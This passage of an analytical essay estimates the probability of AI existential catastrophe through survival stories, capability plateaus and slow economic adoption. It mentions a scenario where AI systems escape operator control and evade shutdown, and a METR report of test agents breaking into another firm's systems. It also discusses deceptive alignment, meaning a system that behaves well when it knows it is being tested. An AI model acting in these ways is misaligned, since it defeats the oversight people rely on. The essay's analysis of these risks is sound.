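This method assumes that the list of survival stories is complete. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out that an incomplete list makes the estimated risk too high, since humanity might survive in a way nobody thought to include. Arguments that start from particular ways AI could destroy humanity give too low a risk, because they miss some of those ways. Survival stories therefore provide an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe and destruction stories a lower one, and Dung recommends using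 both.

The ceiling formula is the simplest case of such an upper bound, with only one survival story. In the first example, the chance that D holds limits the total to 40%, and the misalignment route alone makes it at least 10%. Adding survival stories would lower the upper bound, and adding routes would raise the lower bound.

Dung also checks the two bounds against each other. If someone believes that D is 60% likely and has no leak, and that misalignment alone has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, the lower bound (50%) is above the upper bound (40%), so at least one of the estimates is wrong. Both bounds depend on the estimates behind them, and an upper bound based on too much confidence in a ban may be below the true risk.

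In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their method gives an upper bound, and they are happy to add Dung's world of many rival AI systems as a fifth story. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and estimate how likely each is. The friend might stay away for some other reason, but that would be rather odd.

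The comparison is slightly too reassuring, because people know from experience why guests miss parties, but nobody has yet experienced the arrival of superintelligent AI. The original paper mentioned the fifth story, for example, in only a sentence or two, as an extreme form of oversight. Dung objects that this is not enough, because a story lowers the estimate only if whoever sets the figure for oversight has that story in mind.

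Grossi raises a stronger objection by asking what probability to give a catch-all item for the unlisted ways of surviving. If each of the four known stories has a 50% chance and the catch-all also gets 50%, the risk halves from 6.25% to 3.125%. If the catch-all then turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or even a range, and so probably none for the overall risk either. Forecasters have often failed to foresee the uses of new technologies. Engineers first developed the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories initially declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones.

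Unlisted ways of surviving are a serious problem for an exact figure, but less so for the upper bound, because they can only lower the risk. The fall to 0.39% also depends on treating the newly found stories as independent. In the example of the competent and incompetent worlds, four additional stories of the same kind would reduce the probability of joint failure much less, from 20.6% to 8.4%, because the unknown stories would probably fail in an incompetent world too.

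Grossi has a separate reason to think 6.25% is too low. Some methods of oversight depend on aligned AI, because the best way to watch a powerful AI may be with another one. If alignment fails, those methods fail too. Suppose they made up half of oversight's 50% chance of success. That chance then falls to 25%, and the overall risk rises by half, to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%. A ban is also a crude way of keeping dangerous AI in check. If methods that depend on alignment, methods that depend on a ban and all other methods each account for a third of the 50%, only the last third remains after alignment and a ban have failed, and the risk is 10.4%.

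The direction of this correction seems right, but the exact numbers matter little. They come from dividing probability evenly among a chosen set of categories, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial, and different categories would give different numbers. The 50% for oversight in Cappelen and colleagues' table is already conditional on alignment having failed, so a careful moderate optimist would have included the correction in that figure. Alignment could also fail only partly. Cappelen and colleagues mention research on using weaker AI systems to check stronger ones, and the weaker ones might be trustworthy even if the strongest is not.

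Grossi's most interesting objection is that trying to prevent catastrophe in one way can undermine another way of preventing it. After the big nuclear accidents, he suggests, research funding disappeared, and the world still runs old reactors that are less safe than those engineers might have designed. A frightening AI accident could similarly lead to an attempted ban and the loss of funding for AI research, including research on control. Powerful AI might still arrive, more slowly and mostly through AI improving itself, and the methods for overseeing it would be out of date. Grossi adds that such an AI could see from the historical record that people had tried to prevent its existence, and might conclude that they were a threat.

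A "no" in the row for cultural plateau could therefore mean either that nobody seriously tried to ban powerful AI or that governments tried and failed. The figure for oversight should be an average over both cases, weighted by how likely each is. Because oversight may be much less likely after a failed attempt, a government using the model to decide whether to try for a ban needs a separate figure for each case.

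### Many small doubts multiplied together

Sceptics can also make a disjunctive argument. Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, argues that they only have to be right about any one of their objections to the idea that misaligned AI will kill everyone. If there are ten objections and each has a 20% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

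Hanania then lists eight actual objections, with probabilities that he says he made up.

- Greater intelligence brings rapidly diminishing returns (25%).
- Alignment turns out to be fairly trivial (30%).
- AI seeks power only if someone programs it to (25%).
- AI is benevolent by nature (10%).
- AI finds it useful to bargain with people and keep them around (10%).
- Powerful AI systems keep one another in check (10%).
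- AI research stagnates indefinitely (35%).
- The whole notion of a general "intelligence" is a mistake (35%).

The chance that all eight are wrong is 12%. He lowers this to 4% by allowing a 40% chance that nothing can be done about the danger and a further 40% chance that politics would prevent a solution. The 4% is the probability of a catastrophe that people could have averted, so it is not comparable with the other risk estimates discussed here.

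Hanania is right that a believer in doom cannot dismiss the objections one at a time as improbable and then forget about them. But his calculation works only if each objection is enough by itself to prevent catastrophe and independent of the others. Hanania concedes that the third looks like part of the second and that the first and last are similar. Counting each pair once, at the higher of its two figures, raises the risk from 12% to 22%. Splitting the objections further would not by itself lower the risk, though Hanania thinks the list is easier to split than to shorten and that a longer one would make the case for doom look weaker. If alignment has a 30% chance of being trivial, the various ways it might be trivial must fit within that 30%, unless thinking about them gives a reason to raise it.

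Ten objections that each have a 20% chance of being right do not by themselves imply any particular risk, because the chance that all of them are wrong depends on how they are related. That chance is 11% if they are independent, and 80% if they all depend on the same underlying question, so that they are right or wrong together. It is zero if at least one of them must be right.

An objection can also be correct without removing the danger. For example, even if returns to intelligence diminish steeply, a very large number of AI systems no smarter than people might be dangerous. If each of the ten objections, when correct, independently had a 50% chance of removing the danger, the risk would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, instead of 11%.

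Hanania's list is about misalignment, and most of the conditions on it would not block the other routes. Trivially easy alignment would not stop a dictator or a war, and firms could still replace their workers with AI that never seeks power. Only indefinite stagnation could plausibly block all four routes, and only if it came early enough. If stagnation has the 35% probability Hanania gives it, and would always prevent catastrophe, the combined probability of the four routes is at most 65%.

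One reader replied to Hanania that the same trick works in reverse, since one could list many ways AI might kill everyone and conclude that at least one is bound to happen. Ten independent ways at 20% each would give an 89% chance of catastrophe. Nobody can consistently accept both sets of probabilities. If there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten objections rules out catastrophe, no way of dying can have an overall probability above 11%. The 20% figures for the ways of dying would then make sense only if they assumed that every objection had failed, and the total risk would be 0.107 × 0.893, or just under 10%. Conversely, if somebody was surer of the ways of dying and put the risk at 89%, the chance that any of the ten objections rules out catastrophe could be at most 11%, and no single objection could be likelier than that.

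## A lasting halt in AI capabilities

Hanania gave indefinite stagnation in AI research a 35% chance. Of the eight objections, it was the only one that could plausibly block all four routes. How well it would block them depends on why progress stops, since some causes last much longer than others, and most of all on how capable AI is when it does.

### What could stop progress

For most of the past decade, developers improved AI mainly by training bigger models on more data with more computing power. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), reports that the cost of the computing power used to train a leading model rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. At that rate, a cost of $100 million would grow to $17 billion in five years, and investors will pay that only if they expect to earn it back. On present trends, electricity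 supply would also begin to slow the growth of training runs around 2030, when the largest could use 10,000 times as much computing power as OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.

Training data could also run short. People have written only so much text, and AI-generated text, which makes up a growing share of the web, may be worse training material. Developers partly get around this by having models produce and check their own practice problems, which works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where software can easily check answers.

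Even with plenty of chips, power and data, each increase in these resources might improve AI less than the last. Or today's methods might lack something essential that nobody ever finds, such as a way for a model to keep learning new skills after its release.

Most of these causes would pause AI progress for some years rather than stop it permanently, because new power stations can end an electricity shortage and a missing idea could turn up at any time. AI research has already had two such pauses, known as AI winters, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s. A permanent ceiling would need a deeper cause, such as a physical limit. Hobbs and colleagues compare a halt in AI to the speed of airliners, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases steeply near the speed of sound. But air forces have flown much faster than that for decades, and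 Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003. Airliners stopped getting faster because flying faster was not profitable. If AI stopped improving for the same reason, a government that cared less about profit might continue developing it.

A pause could make the eventual danger worse. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, describes five scenarios. In one, "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 for lack of compute, good data and better designs. The report warns that a sudden breakthrough might then catch institutions off guard. Cappelen and colleagues, who want humanity to survive for thousands of years, make the related point that the shortage of data and the weaknesses of current models may be better evidence about the next few decades than about the next few millennia.

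### The route that needs the least capable AI

Each route to catastrophe needs AI with some minimum level of capability. Write c(R) for the minimum that route R needs, and K for the level at which AI stops improving. The plateau blocks every route only if K is below the lowest of the four minimums:

K < min { c(misalignment), c(misuse), c(conflict), c(disempowerment) }.

If K is above even one of them, that route stays open.

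Nobody knows where these minimums are. Suppose someone thinks that a given plateau has a 90% chance of being too low for catastrophe through misalignment, 80% for disempowerment, 70% for misuse and 50% for conflict (invented figures). The chance that it is too low for all four is at most 50%, and about 25% if the four are independent. Evidence that AI is nowhere near able to take over the world would hardly change this, because conflict is the route most likely to remain open.

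A single scale of capability is a simplification, because each route needs a different mix of abilities and AI's abilities are uneven. In 2026, AI can prove theorems that generations of mathematicians could not, while robots still do badly outside controlled settings such as factories. The minimum capability a route needs can also fall after AI stops improving. GO-Science expects that developers could still gain a good deal from finding new ways to build existing models into products. Chips would get cheaper, so more people could run more copies, and criminals would have years to learn what the models can do. So if AI plateaued just below the lowest minimum, that minimum might later fall below the plateau.

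A plateau also cannot start below the level AI has already reached. A ceiling at the level of 2010 would have closed every route, but the lowest ceiling still possible is roughly the level of December 2026.

### A halt at the level of December 2026

The best evidence on misuse by amateurs comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off.

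Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. AI seemed to help a little with the intermediate steps. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

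The result is reassuring about mid-2025 models, but less so about a halt in December 2026. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since both models and their users will improve. However, the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would.

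For newer models, the main evidence is the developers' own testing. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It describes a model at the lower threshold, CB-1, as able to give someone with a basic technical background meaningful help making a known weapon, and a model at CB-2 as able to do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

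Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the system card's description of an exercise in which teams used the model to write research reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

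The higher threshold matters more for this route, because a known disease is unlikely to kill nearly everyone. A halt in December 2026 would therefore probably keep amateurs from ending civilisation. It would offer less protection against states and other large organisations, which already employ some of the experts that a CB-2 model would replace. Anthropic judged that the earlier Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If progress stopped for good, models at that level would presumably become widely available, some of them without safeguards.

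A catastrophe from misalignment would probably require more capable AI than current AI. To take over, a system would have to carry out a long plan in secret and defeat people who were trying to stop it. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, and thinks Opus 5.5 is far from being able to replace its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic has an interest in reaching that conclusion, but Mowshowitz, who often criticises its safety decisions, tentatively agrees about Mythos 5.2.

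Current AI also looks unable to cause gradual disempowerment, because hospitals, building sites and armies still need a lot of people. But firms would keep adopting existing AI, so the effects of a halt in 2026 might not be clear for decades.

A plateau would help least with the risk of war. Nuclear weapons already exist, so to cause a catastrophe AI only has to make a government more likely to use them, perhaps by speeding up military decisions or by helping to find an enemy's submarines. AI does not have to be very capable to do that. A plateau that everyone recognised would remove the motive for preventive war, but armed forces would still use AI.

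### Two versions of the same slowdown

"Open Frontier" is a second GO-Science scenario in which progress slows. AI is about as capable in 2030 as in Slow Burn, but the world is much more dangerous. The scores below run from 1 to 5.

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of the best AI | 1 | 1 |
| How widely strong AI is available | 3 | 5 |
| Security | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 |
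| Replacement of human workers | 1 | 3 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 |

In Slow Burn, AI helps defenders about as much as attackers. Firms give it little freedom to act alone, and strong cyber defences keep attacks by hostile states from leading to serious confrontations. In Open Frontier, models whose weights anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best private ones. Users can easily remove their safeguards, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. AI systems run weeks-long hacking campaigns. Occasionally, a system escapes its operators' control, gathers resources, evades shutdown and coordinates huge numbers of copies of itself. Cyberattacks by states raise international tension, and AI lets armed forces choose targets in seconds rather than hours.

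GO-Science imagined these futures to test government policy and gives them no probabilities. The worst events in Open Frontier fall well short of extinction. Still, comparing the scenarios shows how a plateau at the same level of capability could be fairly safe or quite dangerous, depending on who has the AI and what they let it do.

A halt in December 2026 would only partly block the routes to AI catastrophe. It would make catastrophe from misalignment or disempowerment much less likely and give some protection against misuse, but it would leave much of the danger of war in place.

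### Whether progress is slowing

Hobbs and colleagues describe four trajectories to 2030. They measure each partly by how long a human expert would take, in hours or days, to do the software tasks that AI could complete at least half the time.

| Trajectory | AI in 2030 | Software tasks | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much as in 2025 | 4 hours | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
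| Progress slows | A useful assistant for well-defined tasks | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | 24 days | Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip power |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or beats people at most or all mental work | Over a month | The falling cost of reading DNA |

Hobbs and colleagues consider a stall, a slowdown, continued progress and acceleration all plausible, and assign no probabilities. Progress could stall if bigger models disappoint and training in step-by-step reasoning helps with little beyond mathematics and code, but they think at least some useful new methods are likely by 2030. Progress could slow because each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before, which may be hard to sustain, though the five American companies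 that spend the most were expected to invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. Progress could continue at its current pace because there seems to be enough room to expand training until about 2030, but problems such as continual learning may be hard to solve. Acceleration depends largely on how much AI can help to improve AI. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between a slowdown and continued progress.

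The paper uses evidence up to October 2025, and part of it is already out of date. GO-Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. This length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. The later figure is three times what the stalled trajectory allows for 2030. AI does unusually well at software, and a bank, for example, would need a much higher success rate. Still, AI did not stall at the level of 2025. Hobbs and colleagues note that progress could also continue for a few years and then stop, which remains possible.

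AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are even harder to reconcile with an early plateau. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, however, says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refuted a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, using an algorithm whose core one of the company's models had found with no human input. Both of GO-Science's slow scenarios, published in June, have AI still struggling to produce new insights in 2030, but AI had passed that point in mathematics within months.

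Mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to train AI in, because computers can check proofs. So these results show that current methods can produce new ideas, but not that they can do so in every field. AI research is the field that matters most for the future of AI.

### AI that does AI research

Hobbs and colleagues summarise several randomised trials of AI tools for programmers, and the results are mixed. At Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers who had the tools completed tasks at a 26% higher rate, and another trial found a gain of about 30%. But in a further trial, experienced programmers working in their area of expertise were about 20% slower with the tools, although they believed the tools had sped them up. All of these trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may help more.

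Research also needs good ideas. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI often struggles to go beyond its training data. Mythos 5.2 had a similar weakness in Anthropic's exercise, where it mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Unless AI gets better at this, human researchers may still have to supply many of the ideas behind each new model.

Measurements at Anthropic give no sign of a plateau. METR (2026) tested whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, using five difficult tasks that included a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Anthropic says outside testing agreed with its own conclusion that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. According to Mowshowitz, by November METR estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times as fast.

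AI could speed up AI research without speeding up progress. In another of GO-Science's scenarios, "Augmented Growth", AI does a large share of AI research by 2030, but the returns diminish because compute and good data are scarce. AI might then do more and more of the work just to keep progress at its usual pace, which would still not be a plateau. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5, it found that the model's abilities in AI research were on the upward trend it had expected, which is little evidence for a plateau.

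### The case for a ceiling

Some well-known sceptics argue that current methods cannot lead to AGI. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argued that making models bigger would not give them reliable reasoning, and that AI would need to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. This was a poor forecast of what AI would soon be unable to do, but Marcus has a better case on the narrower point that size alone would not be enough. Since 2024 developers have relied increasingly on training models to reason step by step, and they also let models use other software, including proof checkers that work with explicit rules. Making models bigger may have had a real limit, but companies found other ways to improve them. An argument that one method is limited supports a lasting plateau only if people also fail to find another.

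Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a mathematical reason for doubt. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of going irretrievably wrong, independently of the others, the chance that an answer of n pieces is right is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate e of 0.1% per piece, an answer of 1,000 pieces is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 pieces almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but newer models often notice and fix their mistakes, so an early error need not ruin everything after it. METR's finding that the tasks models can complete have grown from minutes to hours would be hard to explain otherwise. LeCun also argues that text alone cannot teach a machine how the physical world works. This argument has held up better, and Hobbs and colleagues likewise expect robots to improve more slowly than software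 if current trends continue. Slow progress in robotics would help most against disempowerment and least against people misusing AI, because they can do the physical work themselves.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that self-improving AI would rapidly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Chip makers, for example, need about 18 times as many researchers to double the density of their chips as they did in the early 1970s. Research also has bottlenecks that intelligence alone does not remove, such as the time it takes to run an experiment.

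Cappelen and colleagues give the opposing argument that once AI is about as good as people at AI research, each improvement also speeds up the search for the next one. The disagreement depends on how much more research each generation of AI needs than the last. As an invented example, suppose that the first new generation takes a year to develop, and that every generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation needs three times as much research as the last, the gaps between them grow from 12 months to 18 and then 27. If each needs only one and a half times as much, the gaps shrink to 9 months and then to less than 7, and in theory all later generations, no matter how many, arrive within four years of the start. In practice, something else, such as the supply of chips, would limit progress first.

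Thorstad's argument has held up best of the three, since METR estimates that research at Anthropic runs about twice as fast, which is not yet an explosion. But even in the first case, where the gaps keep growing, new generations continue to arrive. AI would take longer to reach the level that each route needs, and people would have more time to prepare, but the argument gives no reason to expect a plateau below that level.

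Some people doubt that superintelligence makes sense, because intelligence is a bundle of different skills and not one quantity that can keep going up. Cappelen and colleagues mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reply that a mind could think just as a person does but a trillion times faster.

AI would not have to be superhuman to be dangerous either, because millions of human-level systems might be enough. Cappelen and colleagues call this possibility "supernumerosity". A limit on each system's abilities does not limit how many copies people run, and OpenAI has already used about 10,000 agents on a single problem. More copies do not make up for every weakness, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. They help most with work that splits easily into separate pieces, such as searching software for security holes or watching a whole population. In such work, AI might become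 dangerous while still well below the level of a human expert.

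## Slow adoption of AI across the economy

A plateau protects people only if AI stops improving before it becomes dangerous. Slow adoption might protect them even if AI keeps improving, because a system can do little good or harm until people use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a much-discussed essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs.

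### Why adoption takes so long

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods, and diffusion is the spread of those products. Invention can be fast, but innovation and diffusion have their own speed limits.

Safety is one limit on adoption, because it is hard to know in advance how a complicated model will behave outside tests. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most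 still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

Organisations are slow to adopt AI for other reasons too. Much of what a firm knows is not written down, so an AI system cannot read it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

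Critics reply that smartphones and social media, which both spread within years, are better comparisons. The right comparison probably depends on how AI is used, since owning a smartphone does not require anyone to rebuild a factory.

### How slow adoption could block several routes

The essay's most general argument is that an AI system has to prove itself on small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that took orders so literally would therefore fail long before anyone put it in charge of a power grid.

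Narayanan and Kapoor think similar pressures can deal with accidents and with races between companies to cut corners on safety. Such races were common in mining, meatpacking and aviation until regulators made firms bear the costs of their carelessness. Among self-driving car developers, the cautious Waymo has done well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went worse, partly because it is hard to prove that a company's algorithm caused a particular harm.

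For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on defences outside the AI model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can still catch the fraud. Suppliers can also screen orders for materials that could go into a biological weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these defences to work against misaligned AI too, because it would have to get past them as well.

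Slow adoption might block every route to AI catastrophe at once, because it would expose faulty systems while the stakes were low and give people time to build defences that work against both human and machine attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that it would block every route. They describe what they consider the median outcome and decline to give probabilities. Their forecast could be correct even if there were a 10% chance of something far worse.

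### How widely people used AI in late 2026

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine tenths, mainly because they cover different firms and kinds of use. The lowest comes from the US Census Bureau, which counts a business if it used AI for any purpose in the previous two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the Bureau's latest figure as 25% of American workplaces, with computing and publishing firms above 60%.

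The trend is upward, but changes in the survey question make it hard to measure. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), the figure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. It then jumped to about 18% when the Census Bureau started asking about AI in any business function, not just in producing goods or services. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI in October 2026.

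The highest estimate comes from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), in which nearly nine in ten respondents say their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one part of the business. But 36% of them work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, as Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026*, and large firms adopt AI faster. Only 37% of respondents attribute any profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. However, the share of large organisations widely using AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, rose from 27% to 40%.

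Most of this use seems to be shallow. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries early that year. Although 69% of firms used AI, the executives' own use averaged only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work. The table compares survey results reported in Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

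| US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% |
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 53% |

Narayanan and Kapoor look right so far about the economy as a whole. In 2026 AI solved famous problems in mathematics, while most American employees still did not use it every week. But these figures are a weaker guide to the next decade, because one year of data fits either steady or accelerating growth. Daily use will take 14 years to reach everyone if it keeps rising by six percentage points a year, but less than four if it keeps growing by 60% a year.

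The surveys also provide little information about what people trust AI to do, because a clinic that uses AI to write appointment letters counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose cancer. In Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of Census data, use in health care and social assistance rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in less than a year, slightly faster than in business generally. This doesn't refute the claim that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly, since the rise could have come from low-risk tasks.

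### Armed forces that adopt AI early

The essay explicitly excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. Narayanan and Kapoor compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which never caused an arms race, and acknowledge that nuclear weapons did. Their argument therefore does not rule out a catastrophe caused by conflict.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 shows why this omission matters. American commanders used Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform that combines intelligence and helps choose targets. With its help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Former officials suggested that the software had mostly worked as intended, but that its users may have been unable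 to keep up.

One early strike hit a school in the town of Minab, and a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to an intelligence record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed. AI's role was still unclear in October because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

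After the strike, US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That may have been sensible, since software might be good at spotting outdated records. But it means that even a terrible failure can lead an organisation to use more AI in the same line of work, rather than pull back.

The war came nowhere near ending civilisation, and military adoption of AI was not instant, since the Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017. Still, a few governments can make AI central to warfare while most offices hardly use it. Slow civilian adoption might slightly reduce the motive for preventive war if leaders believed that a rival's breakthrough would take decades to turn into power. But leaders who had seen AI help choose a thousand targets in a day would be less likely to believe that.

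### Harm that needs no wide adoption

A small group planning an attack needs access to only one capable model, has no regulator to satisfy, and can tolerate a tool that often fails. The defenders are hospitals, power companies and public agencies, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as slow to adopt AI. Slow adoption could therefore make misuse more dangerous, because attackers would use new models before defenders did. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect call for fast adoption where it matters most, since they want governments to give defenders incentives to adopt AI.

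Attackers do face some delays. The novices in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues had access to leading models and still rarely completed the laboratory work. But that protection comes from the difficulty of handling cells and viruses, so it would be the same if every business used AI.

Misaligned AI can also do harm before anyone outside its developer adopts it. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of a case where AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems. Developers are the first users of their own models, and they give these models access to code and computers long before a hospital would consider buying them.

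The argument that AI must prove itself first also has a gap, because good behaviour in small matters is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous system would behave badly in them. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and people try it on 20 minor jobs that an aligned system would always pass. If a misaligned system is clumsy and fails each job 20% of the time, it has only about a 1% chance of passing all 20, so a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 0.1%. But if a misaligned system knows it is being tested and fails each job only 1% of the time, the same record lowers the probability only to about 8%.

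Narayanan and Kapoor describe this possibility, which researchers call deceptive alignment, as "a mere engineering problem". They point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to catch it lying. Critics reply that models may become harder to understand as they become more capable, that a single undetected failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and that developers in a race have a reason to deploy systems they do not fully trust. Waymo's success is only limited comfort here, because companies can see a rival's car crash and learn from it, but they cannot learn from deception that nobody detects.

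### Slow adoption that eventually reaches everyone

Gradual disempowerment depends on adoption, since people lose their influence as firms and governments replace them. Slow adoption would therefore delay it, perhaps by decades, but a technology can spread slowly and still reach nearly everyone who could use it, as electricity did in factories. If firms replace 2% of human work each year, replacing all of it takes 50 years rather than the five it would take at 20%, but people end up with just as little economic power.

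The extra time from slow adoption would be valuable if people used it to change how they share income and political power. But slow adoption could also make the problem easier to ignore. A government that lost a tenth of its income tax revenue in one year would have to respond, but one that lost half a percent a year might put off responding until workers had little bargaining power left.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people will keep their influence. They predict that as AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. Firms would pay for this because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. When automation makes one kind of work cheap, people move to work that machines cannot yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor worry a good deal about inequality and the concentration of power, but think such harms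 are unlikely to be existential.

If this argument is right, people would stay influential however fast AI spread, as long as human checking remained worth its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a person must approve every decision, usually either the person starts approving without really checking or the firm loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer lighter methods, such as audits and alarms that call in a human only when something looks wrong. Those methods need fewer people, and may need fewer still as AI makes fewer mistakes. Critics also ask what work would be left if AI could do all mental work and robots could do the rest. Some economists answer that customers will still pay for people to do jobs such as waiting tables and acting, but those jobs would not necessarily give people much say in how a country is run.

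### How the authors' position has changed

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in a form meant to hold even if AI learned to improve itself. They wrote that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology, so better design cannot remove them.

By July 2026 Narayanan had added a condition. In a talk to machine learning researchers, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that recursively improves itself. He was not very worried about this, and argued that no lab breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. But the condition matters to anyone who uses slow adoption to limit their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Someone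 who gives such a discontinuity a 30% chance can rely on the framework only for the other 70%, and must estimate the danger after a discontinuity some other way.

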